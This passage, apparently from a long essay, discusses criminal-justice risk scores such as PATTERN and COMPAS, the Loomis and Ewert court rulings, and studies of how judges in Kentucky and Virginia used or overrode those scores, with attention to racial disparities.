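Nobody can count hidden offences directly, so Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020) assume in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* that some share of the people without an arrest did reoffend. They let that share differ by race, recalculate the score's error rates and calibration, and look for the smallest difference in that share that would reverse a finding. On real criminal justice data, even small biases in the arrest record could call conclusions about fairness into question.

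In PATTERN's high violence category, 43% of Black men and 32% of white men had a new violent arrest. If the two groups offended equally often, police must have been about a third more likely to arrest a Black reoffender, for example by arresting 80% of Black reoffenders and 60% of white ones. Beck's figures make a gap that large hard to believe for robbery or serious assault, but it is quite possible for weapons offences.

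In the medium general category, 55% of Black men and 63% of white men had a recorded reoffence. For the true rates to be equal, police would have to miss one in eight Black reoffenders while catching every white one. D'Alessio and Stolzenberg's results show that police can miss Black offenders more often than white ones, but drug arrests show the opposite pattern. The finding that the general scale overpredicts for Black men therefore looks fairly secure, and people who distrust arrest data have particular reason to accept it.

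### Whether abandoning the score would help

The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that any forecast, algorithmic or not, has this problem because it uses the past as a guide to the future. If an event was more common in one racial group in the past, any method that learns from that past will tend to predict it more often for that group. A parole officer who relies on experience uses much the same history as PATTERN, so replacing the tool with the officer would not remove the disparity.

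Mayson is also sceptical of removing factors that correlate with race. PATTERN's history supports that scepticism. Before the tool was used, the Department dropped age at first arrest and voluntary surrender over concerns about racial disparity, but reviewers still found large differences between groups.

On this view, the remedy depends on the source of the disparity. If arrests misrepresent offending, officials should predict something else, such as serious violent crime. If the groups actually offend at different rates, perhaps because of poverty or segregation, a better outcome measure won't close the gap. In that case, Mayson suggests responding to high risk with support rather than confinement where possible.

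Critics reply that a score can apply a pattern more rigidly than human judgement would. Officers disagree with one another and can change their minds, while PATTERN applies the same weights to everyone. Its coding errors affected people across the whole federal system at once. Bernard Harcourt's *Against Prediction* (2007) adds that prediction can reinforce itself, because if officials watch a group more closely due to its record, they will detect more of its offences, which then lengthens the record.

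Defenders answer that writing the pattern down makes it possible to find and correct. PATTERN is good evidence that problems in a written tool can be found. Outside consultants could rerun the developers' code, and comparing hand scores with computer scores could reveal that staff were misclassifying people. Nobody could have run these checks on thousands of unrecorded hunches.

The evidence for correction is much weaker. The reviewers reported in 2021 that the general scale overpredicted for Black women by 6 to 7 points, and the figure was 7.9 in 2024. The obvious statistical remedy is to calibrate the score separately for each race, as PATTERN already has separate scales for men and women. But two people with identical records would then get different scores because of their race, and the Department has said it will consider only "legally permissible options".

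A warden can allow for the limits of arrest as an outcome measure without considering anyone's race. In the latest review, 7% of men and 12% of women were in the lower two categories for violence but in the higher two for general recidivism, like the 35-year-old with 43 points. Only the general scale, which is more exposed to differences in policing, would keep these people from using credits in the ordinary way. Many of them would probably be arrested again for something, so their petitions should not succeed automatically. But a warden has good reason to defer less to the category in these cases and to consider what the person is likely to be arrested for.

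## Loomis and Ewert: two supreme courts on how far a score may be relied on

Wardens, judges and parole boards can choose to give a doubtful score less weight, but two supreme courts have ruled on when the law requires caution. In Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a judge's use of a COMPAS score, calculated with a secret formula that nobody had validated in the state. In Ewert (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a prison service's use of tools developed mostly on non-Indigenous people to score Indigenous prisoners.

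### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

In early 2013 prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. They believed he had been the driver. Loomis said he had driven the car only afterwards, and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges: trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dismissed the others on terms that still let the judge, Scott Horne, consider them.

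According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the background report that Horne received before sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated Loomis high risk on all three scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report warned against using the scores to decide whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor urged Horne to use them anyway. Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision.

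Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the score had violated his constitutional right to due process in three ways. First, he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but he could not check the score because Northpointe treated the COMPAS formula as a trade secret. The court answered that he could check the information used to produce the score. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including 12 past arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, and he was free to argue that the scores were wrong.

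That answer deals with mistaken entries but not with a faulty formula. Reviewers could find the coding mistakes in PATTERN because they had the developers' data and code, but a prisoner could not have found them just by confirming that the listed answers were correct.

Loomis also argued that using COMPAS violated his right to an individualized sentence, because it compares a person with a group. The court agreed that this right could be violated if the score determined the sentence. But it thought a score weighed with other factors gives the judge more information about the individual, and that judges remain free to disagree with it. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases.

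Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS takes sex into account. He believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compares each person with others of the same sex. The court allowed it either way, reasoning that men reoffend more often than women and that a tool that ignored this would misclassify both. Loomis had not made an equal protection claim, so the court did not decide whether the practice violated equal protection.

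### Considering a score without relying on it

In Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that judges may consider a COMPAS score within limits. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. They may use it to divert low-risk people from prison and to set the conditions of supervision. They may also use it to assess whether someone can live safely in the community, but not as the deciding factor. The court reasoned that sentences serve purposes such as retribution and deterrence as well as preventing reoffending, and that a prediction does not show how much punishment a person deserves.

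In effect, courts may use a low score to help keep someone out of prison, but they are not supposed to send anyone there because of a high one. This is close to the rule that survived from Kawamleh's proposal, with no reference to race.

The limits are harder to apply when a defendant might get probation. The choice between probation and prison depends largely on whether the person can live safely in the community. A judge may use the score to assess that safety but not to make the choice itself. Chief Justice Roggensack, who agreed with the result, tried to clarify the rule by saying that judges may consider a score but not rely on it. But suppose the other facts leave a judge evenly torn and a high score settles the matter. Either the rule permits this, and the score has decided that defendant's sentence, or the rule forbids it, and there is little point in showing the judge a score that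 can never change the outcome.

The court avoided this difficulty because Horne later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Horne had treated the high scores as support for a view already formed from Loomis's record. But the scores were based on much of the same record, including the arrests and the failures on parole, so they did not independently confirm that view. A judge who becomes more certain because of such scores is counting the same evidence twice. The court's requirement of independent factors does not prevent this, because a criminal record counts as a separate factor even when the score already includes it.

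### Cautions without quantities

The court also required every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to include a written notice of these limits and of five cautions:

- Northpointe has used its trade-secret rights to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate number of minority offenders as higher risk.
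- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. Agencies need to keep monitoring such tools and updating them as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help corrections departments with treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, *State v. Loomis*, criticised this solution. Its main objection is that a judge who reads the cautions learns to be wary but not how wary to be. The notice does not name the studies or indicate how serious their findings are, and most judges are poorly placed to work that out themselves.

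The caution that nobody has checked the score on Wisconsin's population, for example, leaves a judge unable to tell whether it is too high or too low. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain score reoffend in the national sample, where the base rate is 45%. If Wisconsin's base rate were 35%, correcting for label shift would lower the 60% to about 50%. If it were 55%, the correction would raise the 60% to about 69%.

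The caution about minorities could mislead a judge. The court drew on ProPublica's analysis of Broward County, where error rates differed by race but a higher-risk label was right about equally often for Black and white defendants. A judge who lowered every Black defendant's estimated risk because of the caution would be correcting an error that those figures do not show, although bias in arrests might be a separate reason to lower it.

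Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, wanted judges to explain on the record the strengths and weaknesses of any tool they considered. She doubted that her own court understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. They had nevertheless refused to let Northpointe file a brief, although, she wrote, the court "needed all the help it could get."

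### Whether warnings change decisions

In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin cautions on 878 Americans who had served on juries or had similar experience. Participants saw COMPAS-style machine predictions for fifty real defendants whose later conduct the researchers knew. The cautions changed participants' estimates of the chance of reoffending and their confidence in those estimates, but not their bail decisions. The cautions also did not make participants better at identifying who went on to reoffend.

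The researchers then tried to make the warnings work. Plainer language made essentially no difference, nor did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were. Feedback and rewards for correct answers had a small effect. When the researchers added strong graphical warnings, participants followed the advice less, but mainly when the advice was closer to the truth.

The participants were laypeople deciding about bail, so the results may not apply to judges passing sentence. But they weaken the case for answering the *Harvard Law Review*'s complaint by putting numbers in the cautions. Participants who learned how inaccurate the predictions were did no better, and people in Lin and colleagues' experiment who knew the correct base rate still overestimated risk. If an agency corrected the score before a judge saw it, the judge would not have to adjust it.

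The *Harvard Law Review* comment also raises the problem of anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is available and adjust too little. An online experiment with COMPAS found a large anchoring effect. Researchers showed two groups scores for the same forty defendants, up to three points too low for one group and up to three points too high for the other. The first group rated the defendants' risk at 3.9 on average, and the second at 6.0. A judge could sincerely report that they had only considered a score, even if their own estimate had started from it.

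For similar reasons, Pruss argues in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* that automation bias may undermine the court's assumption that scores merely supplement judgement. However, Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that judges vary greatly in how they use risk assessments and are divided in their attitudes to them. The judges who receive the same notice will therefore include some who trust scores too much and some who already ignore them.

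Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to review the case. *Brief in Opposition* (Schimel and Tseytlin, 2017), filed for Wisconsin, presented it as a case about a court that considers a score without basing the sentence on it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place but did not endorse it. Other state courts have not settled the matter either. Indiana's supreme court had already approved risk scores at sentencing in 2010, but similarly barred judges from using them to set the length of a sentence. Iowa's supreme court did not decide the due process question in *State v. Gordon* (2018) because the defendant, whom two tools had classified differently, had not raised it at sentencing.

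### Jeffrey Ewert's complaint

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Canada's Supreme Court put the responsibility on the agency that used the tools. Jeffrey Ewert, who identifies as Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving life sentences for a murder and an attempted murder in 1984. By the time of the ruling, he had spent more than 30 years in medium- and maximum-security prisons.

Ewert challenged five tools. The Hare Psychopathy Checklist–Revised measures psychopathy, but officials also use it to assess the risk of reoffending. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide predict violent reoffending. The Static-99 predicts sexual and violent reoffending, and staff use the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender in connection with treatment. The Correctional Service of Canada had considered results from some of these tools when it set Ewert's security level,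 refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole.

Developers had built and tested the tools on mostly non-Indigenous people. Stephen Hart, a psychologist who testified for Ewert, thought the tools were more likely than not to work differently for Indigenous prisoners because of cultural differences. He could not say whether the difference was small enough to tolerate or profound. The government's expert testified that the tools were valid and free of cultural bias, but the trial judge gave that evidence little weight.

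The service had known about the concern since 2000, when Ewert began filing grievances. It acknowledged that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners and promised to get an outside opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed his grievance because a review was under way. Federal courts dismissed his case in 2007 and 2008, partly because that review was still in progress. At the later trial, there was no evidence that the service had ever finished it.

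Section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this meant only keeping accurate records, and that a score cannot be accurate or inaccurate, only better or worse at predicting. Justice Wagner, writing for seven of the nine judges, replied that both sides' experts had treated accuracy as testable. The government had also defended the tools as more objective than clinical judgement, which Wagner thought made checking them more important.

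The lower appeal court had required Ewert to prove that the tools were likely to give false results. The Supreme Court held instead that the question was whether the service had taken reasonable steps to avoid relying on inaccurate information, and that a prisoner might need to show only some reason for doubt. This lighter burden matters because the service was much better placed than a prisoner to do the missing research. The service had already tested other tools on Indigenous prisoners and stopped using them for that group, so the research was feasible.

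The other two judges read section 24(1) as covering facts such as a prisoner's age, criminal record and completed courses, but not the validity of psychological tests. They shared the majority's concern about the service's inaction but thought Ewert should have challenged particular decisions through judicial review.

### Why the constitutional claims failed

Ewert also claimed violations of two rights in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and all nine judges rejected both claims. To show that the service had arbitrarily restricted his liberty, he had to prove that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection with predicting risk. A biased tool can still predict better than chance, and Hart's evidence did not rule that out. To establish discrimination as he had alleged it, Ewert needed evidence that the tools actually overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk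 or led to harsher treatment, but he had none.

The lack of research therefore helped Ewert's statutory claim but defeated his Charter claim. This has some logic, since an untested score may also underestimate a prisoner's risk, which Wagner pointed out would endanger the public. But it also lets an agency protect itself from a discrimination claim by never collecting the data that would support one, unless another law requires it to.

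Amy Matychuk titled a commentary on the case *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*, and the success was limited. The court declared that the service had breached its duty, but it did not overturn any decision about Ewert or restore the trial judge's order against using the tools on him. To keep using them, the service had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and it might then have to modify or abandon them.

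In 2019 Parliament amended the Act to make officials consider the systemic and background factors affecting Indigenous prisoners. Officials may count these factors in assessing risk only if doing so could lower the estimate. In 2022 Canada's Auditor General reported that the service was still placing Indigenous and Black prisoners at higher security levels at about twice the rate of others. The Auditor General attributed this partly to the Custody Rating Scale and partly to staff who frequently overrode it. The scale was not one of Ewert's five tools, so research on those tools would not have solved the problem.

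### Who has to fill the gap

Both courts considered scores that nobody had adequately validated for the population in question. Wisconsin warns judges about the scores and lets them decide how to respond, but Canada's prison service must find out whether such a warning is justified. The rulings differ partly because Ewert could use a statute about accurate information, while Loomis relied on due process alone.

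The Canadian approach is a better way to improve scores. The corrections department could validate COMPAS, which no judge in La Crosse could do. The Wisconsin court said that places using these tools must be able to maintain and monitor them, but it attached no penalty for failing to do so, so a department could leave COMPAS untested for another ten years as long as it kept printing the caution.

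*Ewert* is less useful to someone who has to make a decision now. A parole board that met the day after the ruling could have had the same scores in front of it and no guidance on how to weigh them. Courts could combine the two approaches by refusing to let a high score count against anyone until the agency has validated it. This would give the agency a reason to do the research, but officials would lose some useful predictions in the meantime. The rule is therefore easier to justify when a score could lead to long imprisonment than when it could lead to a weekly check-in.

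A duty to validate also becomes harder to meet as groups get smaller. Hart discounted a 2013 study suggesting that the psychopathy checklist did predict reoffending among Indigenous offenders, partly because its sample was small. He also testified that people belong to a cultural group by identifying with it, and that they absorb another culture to different degrees. So the population that needs a separate test may have no clear boundary, which is the reference class problem again. A court that demanded proof for every subgroup would end up banning all scores, including the low ones that help people get released.

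### The right to be treated as an individual

Loomis would have objected even to a perfectly validated score, because it would still have described other people. Northpointe itself says in its guide for practitioners that risk assessment concerns the behaviour of groups and does not predict at the individual level. Some philosophers consider this a moral objection. Ronald Dworkin, for example, held that detaining someone on an actuarial prediction, however accurate, denies them equal respect as an individual.

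A group's reoffending rate is useful evidence about one of its members. If 600 of 1,000 people with a certain score reoffended, the score can't show whether the next person will reoffend, but 60% is a better estimate for that person than 20% or 90% unless someone knows a further fact that sets them apart. The court's caution about groups should prompt judges to look for such facts, and should stop them from reading the risk label as a description of the person's past. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

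The usual reply to Loomis is that every prediction, including a judge's, generalises from other cases. When Horne inferred from Loomis's record under supervision that he would probably fail again, he relied on a belief about how people with such records behave. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. If it is wrong to judge one person by how others behave, it is hard to see why leaving out the COMPAS score would fix that.

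In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, the philosopher Jorgensen largely accepts this reply but thinks the right protects something else. (She published the paper that discusses the Cosmos Club dinner under the name Bolinger.) She points out that more personal treatment is not necessarily better, since a score with hundreds of factors is highly personal and can still be unfair. She adds that it is not enough to say everyone deserves to be presumed law-abiding, because that would not explain what is wrong with using scores after a conviction.

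On Jorgensen's account, being treated as an individual means getting a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. One person's crimes do not weaken another person's claim against extra burdens, even if both belong to the same group. She derives three conditions for using any fact as a predictor. People must be able to control it. They must know that officials use it, and roughly how. And if using it imposes burdens that people cannot avoid, the benefits to those same people must outweigh the burdens.

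The Public Safety Assessment meets the second of these conditions because its points are published, but its points for being under 23 fail the first, because nobody can choose their age. Prisoners can lower their PATTERN scores by finishing courses, but the scores also fall with age, which they can't control. COMPAS fails the second condition because its scoring method is secret, and it also fails the first if being male raises a man's score.

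Removing every factor that fails would make a tool less accurate. In Dressel and Farid's study, a formula that matched COMPAS's accuracy used only two facts, and one was age. Jorgensen also excludes neighbourhood, education, income and previous police contact, because they often reflect disadvantage rather than choice. She grants that a tool built from the remaining factors might not predict well enough to be worth using, and concludes that her conditions rule out the most common uses of algorithms for bail and street crime. She is more optimistic about white-collar crime, where suspects are usually better off and one offence can have many victims.

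Her argument about street crime seems hasty. She says such offences are either very hard to predict, like homicide, or do fairly minor harm that money can compensate. Robbery and serious assault fit neither description, and PATTERN ranks people's risk of a violent arrest much better than chance. Victims of these crimes did not choose their burdens either. If the law may not impose extra burdens on one person for the sake of others, a victim can reasonably ask why they should bear the harm from a risk the court could have reduced.

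Jorgensen is also wary of using only low scores, as the Wisconsin court's rule on diversion comes close to doing. People without markers of disadvantage get low scores more often, and once they are out of prison, the public may lose interest in those still there. That could happen, but it is a speculative reason to keep someone in prison who could safely leave.

More practically, she argues that the more an action harms someone, the more stable the evidence for it should be, meaning that new information would be unlikely to change the prediction. In her view, a score alone is rarely stable enough to justify serious harm. A judge considering prison should therefore look harder for missing facts than one considering a monthly phone call, even if the two scores are the same.

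This account gives little support to Loomis's complaint about group data, because much of his high score presumably came from his own record of arrests and returns to custody, though arrests also depend on the police. His complaint about secrecy was stronger, because nobody outside Northpointe could tell him how much each of those facts had counted against him.

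## Kentucky and Virginia: what judges did when told to consider scores

The Wisconsin court expected judges to consider a score and then make up their own minds. Kentucky had already asked its judges to do roughly that at bail, and Virginia had asked the same at sentencing. In both states judges often departed from the recommendations based on the scores, and some of their reasons were much better than others.

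### Kentucky's law

From March 2011, Kentucky's pretrial officers scored people using twelve yes-or-no questions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists the questions and their points. A pending case adds 7 points, and each of the other risk factors adds 1 to 3. Totals of 0 to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A man with a pending case, a missed court date, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug abuse has 13 points, which is moderate. If the officer also can't verify that he has sufficient means of support, he has 14 points and is high risk.

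Within a day of booking, the officer phoned a judge, described the case and could mention the risk level, which was given only as "low", "moderate" or "high". The judge decided on bail in a few minutes. Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that these levels ranked people without indicating the probability that any of them would miss court or be rearrested. A judge who doubted the base rate therefore had no probability estimate to adjust.

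In June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, required the call between the officer and the judge to include the risk level. It recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation about people at high risk. Judges had to give a reason to override this presumption, but in practice saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough.

The recommendation covered the roughly 90% of cases rated low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing habits would have covered scores below 4, rather than below 14. The legislature was mainly asking judges to accept more risk, so the dispute was about the threshold rather than the prediction.

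### How far release rates moved

Megan Stevenson compared more than a million Kentucky cases from before and after the law. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). The share of low- and moderate-risk people who got out of jail at all rose by only 4 points, probably because many of those excused from paying bail would have paid it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that this share would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, adds that fewer high-risk people were released.

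Even the early change faded, with more than half of it gone by the start of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways." Nobody supervised or penalised judges who ignored the scores. Kentucky also switched to a different scoring system in July 2013, so results from the later years don't reflect the original score alone.

Stevenson found that missed court dates and rearrests before trial both rose after the law. Kentucky therefore got nothing like the gains in the New York simulations, which assumed that courts would follow the algorithm. The increases don't show that the score ranked people badly, because when more people are released, some of them will miss court.

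Another part of the roughly 150-page law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. Judges therefore saw a somewhat different group of defendants after June 2011, which complicates any before-and-after comparison.

### Why a recommendation changed anything

Albright dealt with that problem by dropping the offences affected by the citation rule, and then asked why judges had responded at all, since they could already hear the risk level before the law. If a recommendation only conveys a prediction, it should have no effect on a judge who already knows the risk level.

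Release without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases but hardly changed for high-risk cases. Some of the increase could have come from judges who had never asked for the risk level before the law required them to hear it. To account for this, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The pattern there suggested that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After that adjustment, the recommendation alone still raised release without money bail by 30% to 40% for people near the line between moderate and high risk. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points even for people with a misdemeanour charge and no risk factors, whose low risk must already have been obvious to judges.

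Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the legislature if a released person committed a crime. The results fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if judges thought the legislature was entitled to set the default. Under either explanation, the judges who changed their decisions were mostly not deferring to the score's accuracy.

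### The same score, different bail

The recommendation seems to have given judges more cover in some places than in others. Before the law took effect, judges released 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants without money bail. In an analysis of about 142,000 cases, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised the release rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The gap appeared between defendants with identical scores.

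Black defendants had higher scores on average, so a gap of 3.3 points would have opened even if every judge had followed every recommendation. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the difference came from judges in different counties responding differently, and much less of it from individual judges treating their own Black and white defendants differently. A made-up example shows how this can happen:

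| | Judge in a mostly white county | Judge in a mixed county | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Released without money bail | 54 (60%) | 20 (40%) | 74 (53%) |
| Black defendants | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Released without money bail | 6 (60%) | 20 (40%) | 26 (43%) |

White defendants do better by 10 points across the two counties, even though neither judge treats anyone differently by race. When Albright compared defendants who had the same judge, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Stevenson had similarly found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for regional differences in trends.

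Individual judges may have played a part. An earlier analysis by Albright, which The Intercept reported, found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation for moderate-risk defendants who were Black, and some of that gap remained when comparing defendants who had the same judge. It is also unclear whether a county's racial make-up matters. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less, but this link was no longer statistically significant once Albright controlled for whether the county was rural.

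If arrest data overstate Black defendants' risk, judges should correct those defendants' scores downwards. In Kentucky, judges were instead more likely to override a recommendation of leniency when the defendant was Black.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia introduced two risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. One covers nonviolent offences such as theft, fraud and drug crimes. It is used to identify low-risk people who would otherwise go to jail or prison, so that judges can consider an alternative. The other covers sexual offences and is used to identify high-risk people, for whom the sentencing guidelines allow a longer term. Judges are free to disregard both scores.

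Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac compared sentences before and after the scores came in. Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found no net fall in incarceration and no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The wide variation between judges that Garrett and Monahan found was also in Virginia, although reformers had held up its system as a national model.

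The results were weak partly because judges systematically gave young defendants shorter sentences than their scores indicated. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, and it adds heavily to the nonviolent score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they regard young people as less to blame for what they do.

A judge can do this without disputing the score. Suppose a judge thinks that a missed reoffence does 7 units of harm and that needlessly imprisoning a 45-year-old does 3, which makes the threshold for prison 30%. If the judge thinks needlessly imprisoning a 19-year-old does 9 units of harm, the threshold for the 19-year-old is about 56%. The judge will then imprison the 45-year-old at a risk of 35% but not the 19-year-old at a risk of 50%. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that this omitted payoff problem may have led earlier research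 to overestimate judges' prediction errors.

This defence is much weaker at bail, where the law leaves judges little to consider besides risk.

If judges cancel out the points for age to spare young defendants, they also discard much of the score's predictive value, and the people they spare will reoffend more often than the people they imprison. A state that accepts this could make the leniency explicit by setting a higher threshold for young defendants. That would keep age in the prediction and make the leniency the same in every courtroom.

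Racial disparities are harder to defend in this way. In Virginia, they grew in the courts that appeared to use the scores most. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the research, judges there sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. In Kentucky, the gap came largely from judges who used the recommendation less. Telling judges to rely more on scores, or less, is therefore not a dependable way to reduce disparities.

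### When judges invoke a score and when they ignore it

Court records show that judges departed from scores, but rarely why. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges, nearly half of those who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts, and spent 50 hours watching hearings in one of the courts.

Time pressure led judges to rely on scores, even ones they distrusted. One judge reported often getting the file as the clerk called the case. Another, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, liked to find out why a score was high before deciding whether to agree with it. But Brown found scores most useful when there was no time for that, because the number was quick to find. Judges this short of time would struggle to follow a rule to defer less when the data are doubtful, because they would have to examine the data first.

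When judges did have a view of the case, it often depended on the charge. "Judge Garcia" described a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine and a high score, which the judge dismissed because it came from a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched Garcia detain a man who had a low score but was charged with battery involving a gun with an extended magazine, which Garcia had earlier called a "killing machine".

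Garcia's decision to discount an old record is easier to justify than the decision based on the gun. Discounting an old record may correct a fault in the score, and other judges in the study worried that old convictions, unemployment and the lack of a diploma were proxies for race and poverty. The score left out the gun, so it could be a legitimate reason for an exception. But the New York judges overreacted to the current charge in the same way, and judges seldom find out whether a particular exception improved on the score.

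Judges also feared blame. In one county they talked about a "newspaper rule", meaning they didn't want today's decision to put them in tomorrow's paper. Elections add to this pressure in some places. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk people. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

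The selective labels problem is part of the reason. A released person's crime can end up on the news, but a needless detention stays hidden, so judges put themselves at political risk only when they are more lenient than the score recommends. Esthappan watched judges open hearings by announcing that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions, then say they were deciding "despite the" score when it was unwelcome.

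Esthappan concludes that judges invoke scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, but some of the interviews suggest that they also use scores to justify leniency. "Judge Hall" admitted citing the score when releasing someone the victim wanted locked up, which is the kind of cover Albright describes in Kentucky. The study relies mainly on what judges chose to tell an interviewer, so it is better evidence of which reasons they consider respectable than of how often each reason determines a decision. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79% of judges reported that they always or often decided in line with the recommendation, but Kentucky's judges behaved very differently.

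The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which summarises Stevenson and Doleac's findings, concludes that states should change how they select judges. Kentucky elects its judges, and that may well have contributed to their departures from the scores. But judges in Virginia, where the legislature chooses them, also departed from the scores.

### Experiments with lay people

Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested the effect of scores under more controlled conditions. They recruited people online, gave them descriptions of real defendants and asked them to predict each defendant's risk. Only some participants saw a score.

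People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score did, and they were poor judges of both its accuracy and their own. Seeing the score also led them to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. Green and Chen call this a "disparate interaction" because the bias lies in how people respond to the score and would not appear in a test of the score alone.

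This experiment may not explain the Kentucky gap, which arose mostly between judges in different places. In the experiment, individual participants treated Black and white defendants differently. They were also laypeople, and their decisions affected nobody's liberty. The experiment does show that people can respond to scores unevenly by race, and it gives some support to Albright's earlier finding about moderate-risk defendants.

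In a later experiment, Green and Chen asked participants to decide whom to release as well as to predict. Seeing a score made participants more sensitive to differences in risk when they decided whom to detain, which slightly widened the racial gap in their decisions.

That result is a problem for the otherwise attractive idea that the score should determine the probability and the judge should set the threshold. If seeing a score makes judges give risk more weight relative to everything else, the score affects the threshold too. A judge might show a 19-year-old less mercy than they would have without the score, and not notice.

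Human discretion doesn't always widen racial gaps. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a study in Pennsylvania, where an algorithm helps staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The algorithm alone would have produced a larger gap between Black and white children than the staff's final decisions did. The staff were trained screeners handling one kind of decision, and it would be useful to know what they did that Kentucky's judges did not.

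### Limiting overrides without moving the discretion elsewhere

A state could respond to this by making overrides harder. Green (2020) objects that discretion would move to people less visible than judges. Officials who fill in risk forms already adjust the answers to get the score they think a person deserves. In one study they played down risk factors for minority defendants with low-level offences, and read the facts more harshly for people accused of sexual or violent offences. In 2016 a New York prisoner lost his chance of parole after a coordinator answered "yes" to a question about notable disciplinary issues, although he had committed no infractions in a decade. If a judge or parole board has to follow the score, nobody at the hearing can correct such an answer.

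Politicians can also change the recommendation. After several people released on gun charges in New Jersey were rearrested, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their score.

It would be better to target overrides that judges don't have to explain. A judge who gives "flight risk" as a reason tells a reviewer nothing, because that is the conclusion the score was meant to inform. Rules could instead require judges to name a fact the score left out, an incorrect entry, or an aim other than risk that justifies the decision. Garcia could have met this standard in both cases, and a reviewer could then have checked whether guns with extended magazines are associated with more violence before trial.

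However, written reasons won't reveal a gap like Kentucky's, because each judge's decisions may look consistent. To find one, the state would have to publish override rates by county and race, and compare people with the same score across the state.

It could also let judges depart freely towards leniency but make it hard for them to be harsher than the score recommends. This would let judges keep showing mercy to young people, and it would have blocked most of the overrides that kept low- and moderate-risk people in Kentucky's jails. It would not guarantee equal treatment, because judges can also be lenient unevenly.

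Kentucky has tried a stronger version for minor cases, in a program that releases low-level arrestees automatically, without bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the program cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests before trial rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Because no judge is involved, release doesn't depend on how willing a county's judges are to follow the rule, though any disparity in who qualifies remains. The reduction in detention may make a few more missed court dates acceptable for minor charges. But extending automatic release to serious charges would also free defendants who had just threatened a witness.

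## Dane County and Utah: randomized trials of showing judges a score

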